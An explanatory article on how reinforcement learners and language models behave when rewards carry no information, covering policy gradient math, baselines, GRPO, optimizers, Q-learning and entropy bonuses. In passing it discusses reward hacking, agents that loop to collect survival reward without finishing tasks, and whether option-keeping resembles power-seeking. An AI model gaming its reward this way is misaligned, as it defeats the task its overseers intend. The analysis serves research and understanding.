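# What reinforcement learners and language models do when reward carries no information

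## What does it mean for a reward to carry no information?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system by trial and reward. The system, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that brought high rewards become more frequent. Engineers have used these methods to build programs that play board games, control robots and solve mathematics problems in words.

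Reinforcement learning methods depend on rewards that vary with what the agent does, but sometimes the rewards don't vary in this way. A game may give no reward until the agent reaches a goal that it never finds, or a faulty grading program may pass every answer. Researchers also remove the signal on purpose, replacing grades with coin flips to see what the training procedure does by itself. Coin-flip grading attracted wide attention after *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that it raised a language model's score on a mathematics test by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct grading.

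### Basic concepts

A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A reward is the number the agent receives after acting. Many tasks end, for instance when a robot falls over or a player reaches the exit, and one run from start to end is called an episode.

The return adds up the rewards of an episode, usually with later rewards counting for less. If the rewards are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the return is

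r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives two reasons for discounting: it keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, and it favours reaching a goal sooner. Since both the environment and the policy may involve chance, what training tries to raise is the expected return, the average over all the ways an episode could go. The usual symbol is J(π), where π is the policy.

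A language model is also a policy. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word. Before any reinforcement learning, the model is pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Pretraining leaves it with strong tendencies, called its prior. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes a response to a problem, and a program compares the final answer with the known solution. The program gives the whole response, which may be thousands of tokens long, a single reward of 1 if the answer matches and 0 if it doesn't.

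Entropy and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence describe policies without reference to reward. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability across actions. It is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when the two are identical. Training often includes a KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model.

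### When every policy scores the same

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, supply the definition needed here. They call a reward function trivial on a set of policies if

J(π) = J(π′) for every pair of policies π and π′ in the set.

A reward carries no information when every possible policy has the same expected return, so there is no better policy to learn. Policy gradient methods make sampled actions more or less likely according to how well they scored. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues point out that under random reward the true gradient is zero in expectation, because no change to the policy would improve its expected return.

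The equality holds on average, across all policies, including those the agent has never tried. In any one batch of training data, a coin flip will by chance reward some responses more than others, and an agent that learns from the batch will shift slightly towards those responses. An agent that never finds the exit of a maze sees only zeros, just as it would if there were no reward for the exit. The reward function is still informative, because it ranks a policy that finds the exit above one that doesn't, but the agent has received none of that information.

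Skalse and colleagues write J in a form that makes particular rewards easy to check. Let F(s, a) be the discounted number of times a policy takes action a in situation s. Then J is the reward R(s, a) multiplied by F(s, a), summed over all situations and actions.

- **Zero reward.** Every term is zero, so J is zero for every policy. Zero reward always meets the definition.
- **Constant reward.** If every step pays the same number c, then J equals c times the total of F, which is the expected discounted length of the episode. Constant reward meets the definition if all policies produce episodes of the same expected discounted length. That is true of tasks that never end, where the total is 1/(1 − γ) for everyone, and of tasks with a fixed number of steps.
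- **Random reward.** If chance alone sets the reward at each step, with average p, then R(s, a) is p everywhere and J is what it would be under a constant reward of p. Random reward therefore meets the definition only where constant reward does. A coin flip at every step of a game in which the player can die is, on average, a bonus for staying alive.

RLVR avoids this complication because the model receives one reward per response, usually without a discount, so long and short responses have the same expected return. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines random reward for this setting as a fair coin flip, independent of both the prompt and the response.

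In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that a coin-flip reward has zero mutual information with the correctness of the response, given the prompt and everything that happened earlier in training. They compare two training runs with the same random draws but different answer keys. Nothing in the procedure uses the key, so the prompts, responses, rewards and updates are the same at every step. Changing the answer key therefore doesn't change the distribution of training runs.

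That theorem is about correctness, while the definition above is about the ranking of policies. A reward can carry no information about correctness and still rank some policies above others. For example, a reward of +1 at every step never varies, so its value has no mutual information with anything, but the agent's total reward still depends on how many times it collects the +1.

### Constant reward and the length of an episode

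Suppose each step gives a reward of +1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the agent can influence when the episode ends. A two-step episode has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and a ten-step episode has a return of (1 − 0.9¹⁰)/(1 − 0.9), or about 6.5. An agent that maximises return will prolong the episode. If the reward is −1 instead, the returns are −1.9 and about −6.5, so the agent will end the episode as early as it can.

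*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which adding a constant to the reward reverses the task. An agent on a grid loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, so the best policy takes the shortest route. Adding two points to every step changes the reward per step from −1 to +1, and every optimal policy then avoids the goal. If all episodes had been the same length, the addition would have raised every return equally and left the optimal policies unchanged.

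The +1 reward carries information because it differs from the reward after the episode, which is zero by convention. If the agent kept receiving +1 forever after the end, the two-step and ten-step episodes would both have a return of 10, so the return would not depend on when the episode ended.

Researchers in imitation learning ran into this effect because their rewards had a fixed sign. In one popular approach, a separate network called a discriminator estimates the probability D that an action came from a human or machine expert rather than the agent, and the agent gets more reward for actions that look like the expert's. Two common formulas for this reward are −log(1 − D), which is never negative, and log D, which is never positive. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) pointed out that the first works as a survival bonus, since the agent can keep collecting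 reward by circling near the situations the expert visited without finishing the task. The second pushes agents to finish early, whether or not they have done what the expert did. They acknowledged that work on reward design had already described the looping in 1999.

They then measured how well an agent could do with only the sign of the reward. They froze the discriminator at D = 0.5 for every action, which turns the positive formula into a constant reward of about 0.69 per step, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. With no demonstrations and no learned reward, the agent reached about a third of the expert's score, which was better than a policy trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Hopper's own scoring includes a bonus for survival, so some of that score came from staying upright, the only behavior that a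 constant positive reward encourages.

Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, named the two effects survival bias and termination bias. They also ran the reverse of the Hopper test. In simple grid worlds where an episode ended only when the agent reached the goal, an agent given a constant negative reward learned the task, again without demonstrations. This result depends on the goal being the only way to end an episode. In worlds where lava or the wrong door also ended the episode, agents trained with the negative reward formula settled on poor policies.

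Survival bias can occur even when the reward isn't constant. Jena and colleagues considered an ideal discriminator that rewards each expert action and no others. An agent can copy the expert up to the last step and then alternate between rewarded and unrewarded actions forever. If the discount factor exceeds about 0.618, that agent gets more discounted reward than the expert, and discount factors used in practice are close to 1.

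### Fresh noise and fixed random rewards

"Random reward" can mean two different things. On a machine with two buttons, each press might trigger a new coin flip, with a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Both buttons then give 0.5 on average, and a million presses would reveal no difference between them. Alternatively, the manufacturer might have flipped a coin once for each button and wired in the results, so that the left button always gives 1 and the right always gives 0. A learner can discover this wiring in two presses, even though it was decided by chance.

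A reward function that is drawn at random once and then held fixed is fully informative. It ranks policies as sharply as a carefully designed one, and an agent can optimise it even if the resulting behaviour looks pointless. Reward carries no information when every action available in a given situation has the same expected reward over repeated tries. The power-seeking theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2021 concerns fixed reward functions, so it doesn't directly apply to rewards that are drawn afresh each time.

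The same ambiguity appears in work on language models. One experiment in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a random integer between 1 and 1,000 as the "correct answer" to a mathematics problem. The integer is unrelated to the problem, but if it is 417, a policy that answers 417 earns the reward every time, and one that answers correctly almost never does. A model that rarely writes 417 would receive mostly zeros in practice, so its experience would resemble zero reward even though the reward function is informative.

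### Rewards for form and for wrong answers

Researchers use "spurious reward" for any reward unrelated or opposed to correctness, and most spurious rewards carry plenty of information. A format reward, for example, depends on the form of a response. Shao and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to every response that contained a non-empty answer box, whatever the box contained. Expected return under this reward ranges from 0 for a policy that never includes such a box to 1 for a policy that always does. Training can therefore teach a model to include boxes, and it may also reinforce any habits that tend to accompany them.

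Reward for wrong answers is informative too. If a program gave a reward of 1 for every incorrect answer and 0 for every correct one, each policy's score would be one minus its ordinary score, so the ranking of policies would be reversed but no information would be lost. Shao and colleagues used a milder version. They had the model answer each training problem 64 times, took the most common answer, and kept only the problems where that answer was wrong. They then rewarded the model for giving that answer. They suggest that such labels might still help because many of the wrong answers are close to the right ones, so mostly sound reasoning is rewarded, and because the model gets no reward unless it produces an answer that the program can extract.

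In Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the study, explained how the random reward differed from the others using the advantage, which is how far a response scored above or below the average for its prompt. Of the rewards the team compared, only the random one, a fresh coin flip each time, produced advantages that did not depend on what the model had written.

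### Four situations

Evidence about uninformative reward comes from four situations, and a finding in one need not hold in another.

When training starts from scratch, the network's weights are random, so its early behaviour reflects little besides its design and those initial weights. Most experiments with game-playing and robot-control agents start this way.

An already trained system has habits, and updates during further training can strengthen or weaken them even when the reward has nothing to do with them. Systems with the same current skill can also respond differently to the same training. Mao and colleagues trained two checkpoints (copies saved at different points in training) of the open language model OLMo. Both initially solved 3.5% of a set of synthetic arithmetic problems, but the same training with correct rewards brought one to 8.5% in its best run and the other to 55%.

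Running a finished model involves no reward, which is different from a reward of zero. A reward of zero is a number used in a learning update, and a finished model's weights are no longer updated. When its options are equally good, what it does depends on the policy it learned in training.

Finally, a prompt can describe rewards to a model. The weights stay fixed here as well, and the model processes the reward like any other text. *TR-ICRL* (2026) tested such reward messages on the model Qwen2.5-7B. Misleading messages gave lower accuracy than messages that agreed with the majority answer, but higher accuracy than the plain baseline. The paper attributes the improvement over the baseline to questions the model always gets wrong, where a message calling the answer wrong happens to be accurate and prompts a second attempt. Even a message announcing a reward of zero can act as a hint, because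 its wording may imply that the answer was a mistake.

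## What do learning updates do without a signal?

A learning algorithm still computes updates when the rewards rank no policy above another. How those updates affect the agent's behaviour depends on details such as a starting value or the average that the code subtracts from each reward. These details matter much less when the reward is informative.

### The average update is zero

Policy gradient methods treat expected return as a function of the policy's weights and try to move the weights uphill. REINFORCE, one of the oldest, estimates the slope from sampled actions. After the agent takes action a and receives reward R, REINFORCE changes the weights θ by

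Δθ = η · R · ∇log π(a)

where η is the step size and ∇log π(a) is the direction that raises the log-probability of a fastest. A positive reward makes the action more likely, and a larger reward does so more strongly.

Suppose the reward is always c. To find the average update, weight each possible update by the probability of the action behind it (leaving out η, which only scales the result):

Σ π(a) · c · ∇log π(a) = c · Σ ∇π(a) = c · ∇Σ π(a) = c · ∇1 = 0

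The first equality holds because ∇log π(a) = ∇π(a)/π(a). The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

A random reward that doesn't depend on the action also gives an average update of zero. The average of a product of two independent quantities is the product of their averages, and the average of ∇log π(a) is zero. For a language model, a is the whole response. The derivation doesn't cover a constant reward per step when the agent can affect the episode's length.

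Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux (2020), in *An operator view of policy gradient methods*, describe the same fact without gradients. They split REINFORCE into two steps: multiply the probability of each possible run by its return, then find the achievable policy closest to the result. The first step multiplies expected return by 1 + Var(R)/E[R]², so if every run has the same return, the variance is zero and expected return stays the same. Coin-flip reward has positive variance, so the first step makes the rewarded runs more probable. But the policy can't influence the coin flips, so the closest achievable policy is the one the agent started with.

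The average update can also be zero when the reward is informative. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* that the expected gradient is zero whenever all the actions a policy still takes give the same reward, even if an action it never takes would give more.

### Single updates make the policy wander

An average of zero still leaves room for individual updates that are not zero. The simplest example is a bandit, a problem with one situation and several actions, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Take two arms, left and right, that both pay 1 every time. The policy keeps a number for each arm, its preference, and a softmax function turns preferences into probabilities:

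π(left) = e^θ(left) / (e^θ(left) + e^θ(right))

*Small steps no more* (2025) gives the REINFORCE update for this policy. The pulled arm's preference rises by η(1 − π)R, where π is that arm's probability, and every other arm's preference falls by η times its own probability times R.

When both preferences are 0, the agent is equally likely to pull either arm. If the step size is 0.1 and the agent pulls left, the left preference rises to 0.05 and the right one falls to −0.05. The difference between them, called the logit, is now 0.1, which gives left a probability of about 52.5%. If the agent had pulled right, the probability of left would have fallen to about 47.5%. Either way, the agent becomes more likely to repeat its first choice, even though the arms are identical.

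As left becomes more likely, each further left pull has a smaller effect and each right pull a larger one, and the average change in the logit stays at zero:

| Probability of left | Change in logit after a left pull | Change in logit after a right pull | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +0.100 | −0.100 | 0 |
| 90% | +0.020 | −0.180 | 0 |
| 99% | +0.002 | −0.198 | 0 |

So the updates don't favour either arm on average, but they also don't pull the policy back to 50:50. If we treat the logit as a continuous random walk, the policy first reaches 90:10 in either direction after roughly 600 pulls on average, and 99:1 after roughly 6,000.

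A martingale is a process whose average change is always zero. By a standard theorem, a martingale with bounded steps either settles at a finite value or swings without limit in both directions. The logit can't settle, because its steps don't shrink to zero while it stays finite. The policy therefore keeps alternating between getting arbitrarily close to always pulling left and arbitrarily close to always pulling right. Consistent with this, *Small steps no more* proves that for any number of arms and any constant step size, this update samples at least two arms infinitely often. Its main theorem, that the policy converges to the best arm, assumes that no two arms have the same average reward. The paper leaves ties as an open question.

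If a fair coin sets each reward to 1 or 0, half the pulls leave the logit unchanged and the other half change it as before, so the policy wanders about half as fast.

An informative reward adds drift to the wandering. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) studies a continuous version of the same algorithm. In this version, the drift of the two-arm logit is 2ηΔπ(1 − π), where Δ is the difference between the arms' average rewards, so when Δ is zero the logit moves only because of noise.

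Lattimore also analyses two nearly equal good arms among many bad ones. The bad arms lose probability quickly, and the good ones gain it at different rates. Unless the step size is very small, around the square of the gap between the two good arms, training in effect picks one of them at random. That arm has nearly all the probability by the time the bad arms have negligible probability.

A small lead grows here, though it didn't with two arms alone, because the expected change in an arm's preference is proportional to its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose arms A and B both give a reward of 1 and C gives 0, and the policy chooses them with probabilities of 40%, 20% and 40%. The average reward is 0.6, so A's preference rises in proportion to 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 and B's in proportion to 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. Learning to avoid C therefore widens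 the gap between A and B, even though their rewards are equal.

### Subtracting a baseline

Most policy gradient methods replace the reward R in the update with the advantage R − b, where the baseline b is usually an estimate of the average reward. By the derivation above, subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the action leaves the average update unchanged.

In the two-arm example, a baseline of 1 makes every advantage zero, so the policy doesn't change. In practice, the baseline has to be learned. Garg and colleagues use a running average that moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new reward. If it starts at 0 and that fraction is 0.1, the advantage is 1 on the first pull, 0.9 on the second and about 0.39 on the tenth. The policy drifts briefly and then stops changing, with a standard deviation of about six percentage points around 50:50.

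Under coin-flip reward, even the ideal baseline of b = 0.5 leaves noise in the updates, because each pull still has an advantage of +0.5 or −0.5. The average squared advantage falls to 0.25, from 0.5 without a baseline, so the policy still drifts, but more slowly.

Researchers long valued baselines mainly for reducing noise of this kind. In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) showed that baselines also affect how likely the agent is to repeat its actions. When the baseline is low, most advantages are positive and the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, which they call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most advantages negative, so the agent becomes less likely to repeat itself and its policy stays spread out for longer.

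To separate this effect from noise, they compared baselines equally far above and below the variance-minimising one, so that the updates had equal variance. In a bandit problem with three arms giving rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, all fifteen runs with the higher baseline settled on the best arm, while some with the lower baseline settled on the arm with a reward of 0.7. In a four-room grid world, agents with the lowest baseline got stuck on a policy that reached none of the three goals within the time limit.

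### When wandering ends in near-certain choice

Chung and colleagues ran these experiments with natural policy gradient, a variant that measures step size by how much the policy changes instead of how much the weights change. For a softmax bandit, it raises the pulled arm's preference by η(R − b)/π and leaves the others unchanged. The updates stay large near certainty. With η = 0.1, a reward of 1 and no baseline, the logit of an arm with 99% probability rises by about 0.1 per pull, compared with 0.002 under the plain update.

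They proved that this can trap the agent permanently. With two arms that give rewards of 1 and 0, and any fixed negative baseline, there is a positive probability that the agent pulls the zero-reward arm forever. A baseline of −1, for example, turns that arm's reward of 0 into an advantage of +1, so every pull makes the next one more likely. In simulations with 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% of runs ended on the zero-reward arm as the step size increased. The plain policy gradient converges to the better arm in the same problem, but Chung and colleagues found that it could first stay near the worse one for a long time.

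Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this into a general test. The test assumes that the agent pulls the same arm every time, and measures how fast the probability of pulling any other arm shrinks. If that probability shrinks like 1/t^α after t pulls, α is the algorithm's committal rate for that arm. An algorithm that is certain to find the best arm must have a committal rate of at most 1 for every other arm.

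The plain softmax update has a rate of exactly 1. In the two-arm example, the probability of the neglected arm after t pulls of the other arm is about 5/t. The sum of 5/t over all t is infinite, so an endless run on one arm has probability zero. Under natural policy gradient, the neglected arm's probability shrinks exponentially, so the corresponding sum is finite and an endless run is possible. Mei and colleagues prove that the policy then has a positive probability of converging to any arm, including the worst.

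Their theorems assume positive, noiseless rewards and a single best arm, which excludes exact ties. But the argument that an agent can keep pulling one arm forever uses only that arm's rewards, so it also works when both arms give a reward of 1. With a step size of 0.1 and no baseline, the agent always has at least about a 0.2% chance of never again leaving the arm it currently favours. Because this is true at every step, the agent eventually settles on one arm permanently, and from a 50:50 start each arm is equally likely to be the one. A constant reward therefore makes the policy wander endlessly under one update rule and settle permanently on an arbitrary arm under another, although the average update is zero in both.

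Mei and colleagues describe two other outcomes. A rule that never changes the policy leaves it where it started, and natural policy gradient with a baseline above the best reward keeps the policy moving forever without settling on any arm. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) suggests that limiting how strongly the policy commits to an arm may be a more important benefit of baselines than reducing variance.

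How far this applies to large systems is uncertain. Mei and colleagues argue that the popular algorithm PPO (proximal policy optimization), from which GRPO was developed, is based on natural policy gradient, and that this explains why PPO's results vary so much with the random seed. But their proofs are for policies with a separate preference for each action, whereas in a neural network an update for one situation also changes the policy in others.

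### Noise can free a stuck policy

A policy that almost always picks one action is hard to change, even when another action is better. Garg and colleagues used a three-armed bandit whose arms paid 0, 0 and 1 on average, and started the policy with more than 99.9% of its probability on the first arm. They trained it for 1,000 steps with either the usual estimator or an alternative that changes only the preference for the arm the agent pulled, by the advantage R − b.

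With random noise added to the rewards, the agent using the alternative estimator learned to pull the good arm, while the agent using the usual estimator stayed stuck. Without noise, both stayed stuck. The usual estimator multiplies each advantage by one minus the probability of the arm that the agent pulled. When the agent is nearly certain to pull that arm, this factor is almost zero, so the noise has almost no effect. The alternative estimator doesn't scale the noise down, so the noise can shift the agent's preference until it tries other arms.

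Noise therefore helped only when the update rule did not filter it out, and it led to the good arm only because a good arm existed. Garg and colleagues note that averaging over a large batch also weakens the effect.

The alternative estimator's average update equals the true gradient only if the baseline b is accurate. When every arm gives the same reward c, the true gradient is zero, but this estimator changes each arm's preference by an average amount proportional to π(a)(c − b), where π(a) is the probability of choosing that arm. If b is too low, the most likely arms gain most and the policy moves towards certainty, while if b is too high, those arms lose most and the policy moves towards equal probabilities.

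### Groups of responses in GRPO

GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models, takes its baseline from the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std is the standard deviation. Every token in the response gets this advantage.

If all the rewards in a group are identical, each one equals the mean, so the numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, and *OR Else* (2026) adds a small positive constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the group contributes no policy gradient, regardless of the size of the reward. *DeepSeekMath* puts its KL penalty directly in the loss, where it can still act.

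Identical rewards are common in ordinary training, since a model may solve an easy problem on every attempt and a hard one on none. *DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system for language models, discards prompts whose attempts all earn the same reward and keeps sampling until every group of attempts in the batch has mixed results. This step, the last of several changes, raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a US high-school mathematics competition, from 42% to 50%. *DAPO* and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) explain that groups with no gradient shrink the batch's overall gradient and make it more sensitive to noise. Under a constant reward, the *DAPO* filter would reject every prompt, so the batch would never fill.

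Suppose each reward is a coin flip. With 16 responses per prompt, as in *DAPO*, the chance that all 16 get the same reward is 1 in 32,768, so nearly every group produces an update. Because the rewards are independent of the responses, each response's expected advantage is zero and the average update is again zero, though clipping can make it nonzero.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes information about how much the rewards differ. Two responses with rewards of 1 and 0 get advantages of +1 and −1, and so do two responses with rewards of 0.5001 and 0.4999, if the constant in the denominator is much smaller than the difference. A constant reward produces no update, but an almost constant one, perhaps from a grading model with slight random variation, can produce updates as large as those from correct grading.

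### What the optimizer adds

In most training code, an optimizer converts gradients into weight changes, and it may keep changing the weights when the gradient is zero.

Momentum replaces the current gradient with a running average of recent ones. If the gradient has been zero since training began, the average is also zero and the weights don't change. If a useful reward disappears partway through training, the weights keep moving in the old direction for a while. With the common momentum coefficient of 0.9, this remaining movement adds up to about nine ordinary steps.

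Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, with or without a gradient. In the two-arm bandit, it pulls both preferences towards zero and the policy back towards 50:50. The effect depends on the step size. *DAPO* uses AdamW, an optimizer with built-in weight decay, with a step size of one millionth. With a decay setting of 0.01, a thousand updates would shrink the weights by about one part in 100,000. In a small control network with a step size of 0.0003 and the same decay setting, the weights would shrink by about 95% over a million updates without a gradient.

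Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based, divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of that gradient's typical size. Multiplying every gradient by 1,000 therefore hardly changes the steps, and in a single step faint random gradients can move the weights as far as strong, consistent ones. After a long stretch of zero gradients, the size estimate is close to zero, so with the usual settings the first new gradient can cause a step about three times the normal size.

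Rescaling updates can also make their average nonzero. When the bandit policy chooses one arm 90% of the time, nine small steps towards that arm balance one large step away from it. If the optimizer gave every step the same length, the policy would move towards the favoured arm nine times out of ten and soon choose it almost every time. Mei and colleagues prove that policy gradient with normalised steps can converge to any arm, as natural policy gradient can. Adam divides by a long-run average of gradient size instead of the current gradient's size, so its bias in this example is small when the policy is near 50:50. The bias grows as one arm becomes rare, because each unusually large gradient also raises the average that Adam divides it by.

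### Q-learning and its starting values

Q-learning stores no probabilities. It learns a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s, an estimate of the return from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After the agent receives reward r and reaches situation s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)]

where α is the step size, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is the highest value among the actions available in s′. A greedy agent then picks the action with the highest value. Most training adds occasional random actions so that every action gets tried.

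If the reward is always 0 and all values start at 0, the bracket is always 0 and the values never change. All actions stay tied, so the agent's behaviour depends on how the code breaks ties. The argmax function in Python's NumPy library returns the first of several equal entries, so a greedy agent that uses it always takes the first action. A greedy agent whose code breaks ties at random acts at random, even though it has learned the same values.

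Random starting values remove the ties. Repeated updates under zero reward shrink all the values towards 0, and as Ghosh and colleagues note, each full round of exact updates multiplies the largest error by at most the discount factor. But a greedy agent uses only the order of the values. Suppose two actions both return to the same situation, with starting values of 0.3 and 0.1, α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. If the agent keeps trying both actions equally, the difference between their values shrinks by 10% per round. After 50 rounds it is about 0.001, and the action that began with the higher value still has it. In larger problems the order can change, because actions lead to situations with different starting values.

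A purely greedy agent updates only the action it takes, so its behaviour depends on the sign of the starting values. If two actions start at 0.3 and 0.1, the first action's value falls by 1% each time the agent takes it. After 110 steps that value drops below 0.1, and the agent switches to the second action, then alternates between the two as both values shrink. If the actions start at −0.1 and −0.3 instead, the first action's value rises towards 0 and the agent never tries the second.

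Now suppose the reward is 1 at every step of an endless task with a discount factor of 0.9. The correct value of every action is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and all the values approach 10 if the agent keeps trying every action in every situation. Subtracting 10 from every value gives the zero-reward problem, so starting from 0 with a reward of 1 is equivalent to starting from −10 with a reward of 0. A constant reward doesn't rank the actions, but its sign still affects what a purely greedy agent does in a single situation. If all values start at 0, a reward of 1 raises the first action's value above the others, so the agent keeps repeating it. A reward of −1 lowers that value below the others, so the agent explores another action.

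When rewards are coin flips and the step size is constant, the learner's value estimates never settle. They fluctuate with recent rewards, and the greedy choice changes with them. Overestimates tend to be corrected sooner than underestimates, because the learner chooses overvalued actions again but may not retry undervalued ones for a long time.

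## What do bonuses for randomness and penalties for change do when reward is constant?

Most reinforcement learners maximise reward plus another term, such as an entropy bonus for acting more randomly or a KL penalty for moving away from a reference policy. Agents that learn offline, from a fixed set of recorded data, often have a penalty for actions that are rare in the data. These terms modify what the agent learns when reward differs between policies, but when every policy earns the same reward, they alone determine which policy is best, however small their weight.

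In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2019) explain that researchers use entropy bonuses to stop policies from becoming deterministic too early. They trained an agent on a 5×5 grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. Even with exact gradients, about a quarter of the random starting points led to the worse policy. An entropy bonus that shrank during training brought that share to zero.

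### The best policy for a single choice

Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, derive the best policy when the agent makes one choice. Let r(a) be the expected reward of action a, ρ the reference policy, and τ the weight of the KL penalty. The agent maximises

E[r(a)] − τ · KL(π ‖ ρ)

Now define a policy

π\*(a) = ρ(a) · exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = τ log π\*(a) − τ log ρ(a) + τ log Z. When we put this into the objective, the terms with ρ cancel and leave

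τ log Z − τ · KL(π ‖ π\*)

Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the best choice of π is π\*.

If every action has the same reward c, the factor exp(c/τ) appears in every term and in Z, and cancels. The best policy is then the reference policy ρ, whatever the values of c and τ. An entropy bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty with ρ uniform over the n actions, because the KL divergence of π from a uniform policy is ln n minus the entropy of π. With an entropy bonus and a constant reward, the best policy therefore chooses uniformly.

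Suppose the reference policy picks A 80% of the time and B 20%. If the rewards are equal, the best policy is also 80:20. If B's reward is 1 higher than A's and τ is 1, the odds of B rise by a factor of e, about 2.7, and the best policy is roughly 60:40. If τ is 0.1, the factor is about 22,000 and the best policy almost always picks B.

A noisy learner may not stay near the best policy. The two-arm bandit is an example, again with both arms giving a reward of 1, no baseline and a step size η of 0.1. An entropy bonus with weight τ changes the logit x by an average of −2ητxπ(1 − π) per pull, where π is the probability of the left arm. This moves the policy towards 50:50, but only weakly when one arm is nearly certain, and the noise from the rewards can outweigh it. If we treat the logit as continuous, a weight of 0.1 keeps the policy between 20:80 and 80:20 about 70% of the time. With a weight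 of 0.01, one arm's probability is above 99% over 90% of the time in the long run. A baseline of 1 would remove the noise, and even the weaker bonus would then bring the policy to 50:50.

### Why total entropy favours keeping options open

When an agent makes several choices in a row, maximising total entropy is different from choosing uniformly each time. Suppose one action ends the episode and another leads to a second state with three actions, each of which ends the episode. All rewards are zero, there is no discounting, and the entropy bonus has a weight of 1.

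An episode that has ended produces no more entropy, so stopping has a value of 0. In the second state, the agent maximizes entropy by choosing uniformly among the three actions, so continuing has a value of ln 3, about 1.10. These values replace r(a) in the formula for a single choice. The odds of continuing against stopping are therefore exp(ln 3) to exp(0), or 3 to 1, and the agent continues three times in four.

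| Probability of continuing | Entropy of the first choice | Expected entropy of the second choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.55 | 1.24 |
| 75% | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Counting whole episodes gives the same answer. *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-Appreciated Rewards* (Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans, 2016) shows that when reward comes at the end, the best policy gives each complete sequence of actions a probability proportional to exp(reward/τ). The four possible sequences here have the same reward, so each has a probability of one quarter. Three of them begin by continuing, so the policy continues at the first step with a probability of three quarters.

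The agent thus tends to keep its options open even though no outcome is rewarded, which may or may not amount to power-seeking. With zero reward, the weight of the bonus, τ, doesn't affect this preference, because it multiplies the value of continuing and then divides it in the exponent. But τ does determine how much reward it takes to reverse the preference. An extra reward of τ ln 3 for stopping makes stopping and continuing equally likely, which is about 1.1 when τ is 1 and 0.011 when τ is 0.01. Discounting also weakens the preference. With a discount factor of 0.9, the odds of continuing fall from 3:1 to about 2.7:1, so the agent continues 73% of the time.

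Many algorithms apply the bonus only to the current step. The second state then adds nothing to the value of continuing, so the best first choice is 50:50. Yu, Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?*, call the one-step version an entropy cost and the version that counts future entropy an entropy reward. PPO uses only the cost, while soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for robot control, uses both. Yu and colleagues report that an earlier comparison on six Atari games, which had informative scores, found the version with future entropy "the same or possibly better". Under constant reward, the choice of version changes which policy is best.

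A KL penalty doesn't have this effect, even when it counts future steps. A policy that copies the reference everywhere has a penalty of zero at every step, the lowest possible. If the reference is uniform, the best first choice in the example is again 50:50. For a single choice, a KL penalty towards the uniform policy was equivalent to an entropy bonus. Over several steps the two can differ, because the entropy at a step with n actions is ln n minus the KL divergence from uniform. An entropy bonus therefore adds an extra reward of τ ln n at each such step. If n is always the same, this extra reward is a constant survival bonus, like the one in the Hopper test. If n varies, it also rewards the agent for reaching situations with more actions.

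### Agents that prolong episodes to collect entropy

Yu and colleagues saw this survival bonus interfere with tasks that had an informative reward. In one, an agent started at the left end of a chain of five positions and lost 0.05 per step until it reached the right end, the only way to end the episode. With an entropy weight of 0.2, a random policy earned a bonus of about 0.14 per step, nearly three times the penalty. SAC with that fixed weight rarely learned to reach the right end. When SAC could lower the weight during training, it learned the task, but more slowly than versions without the survival bonus.

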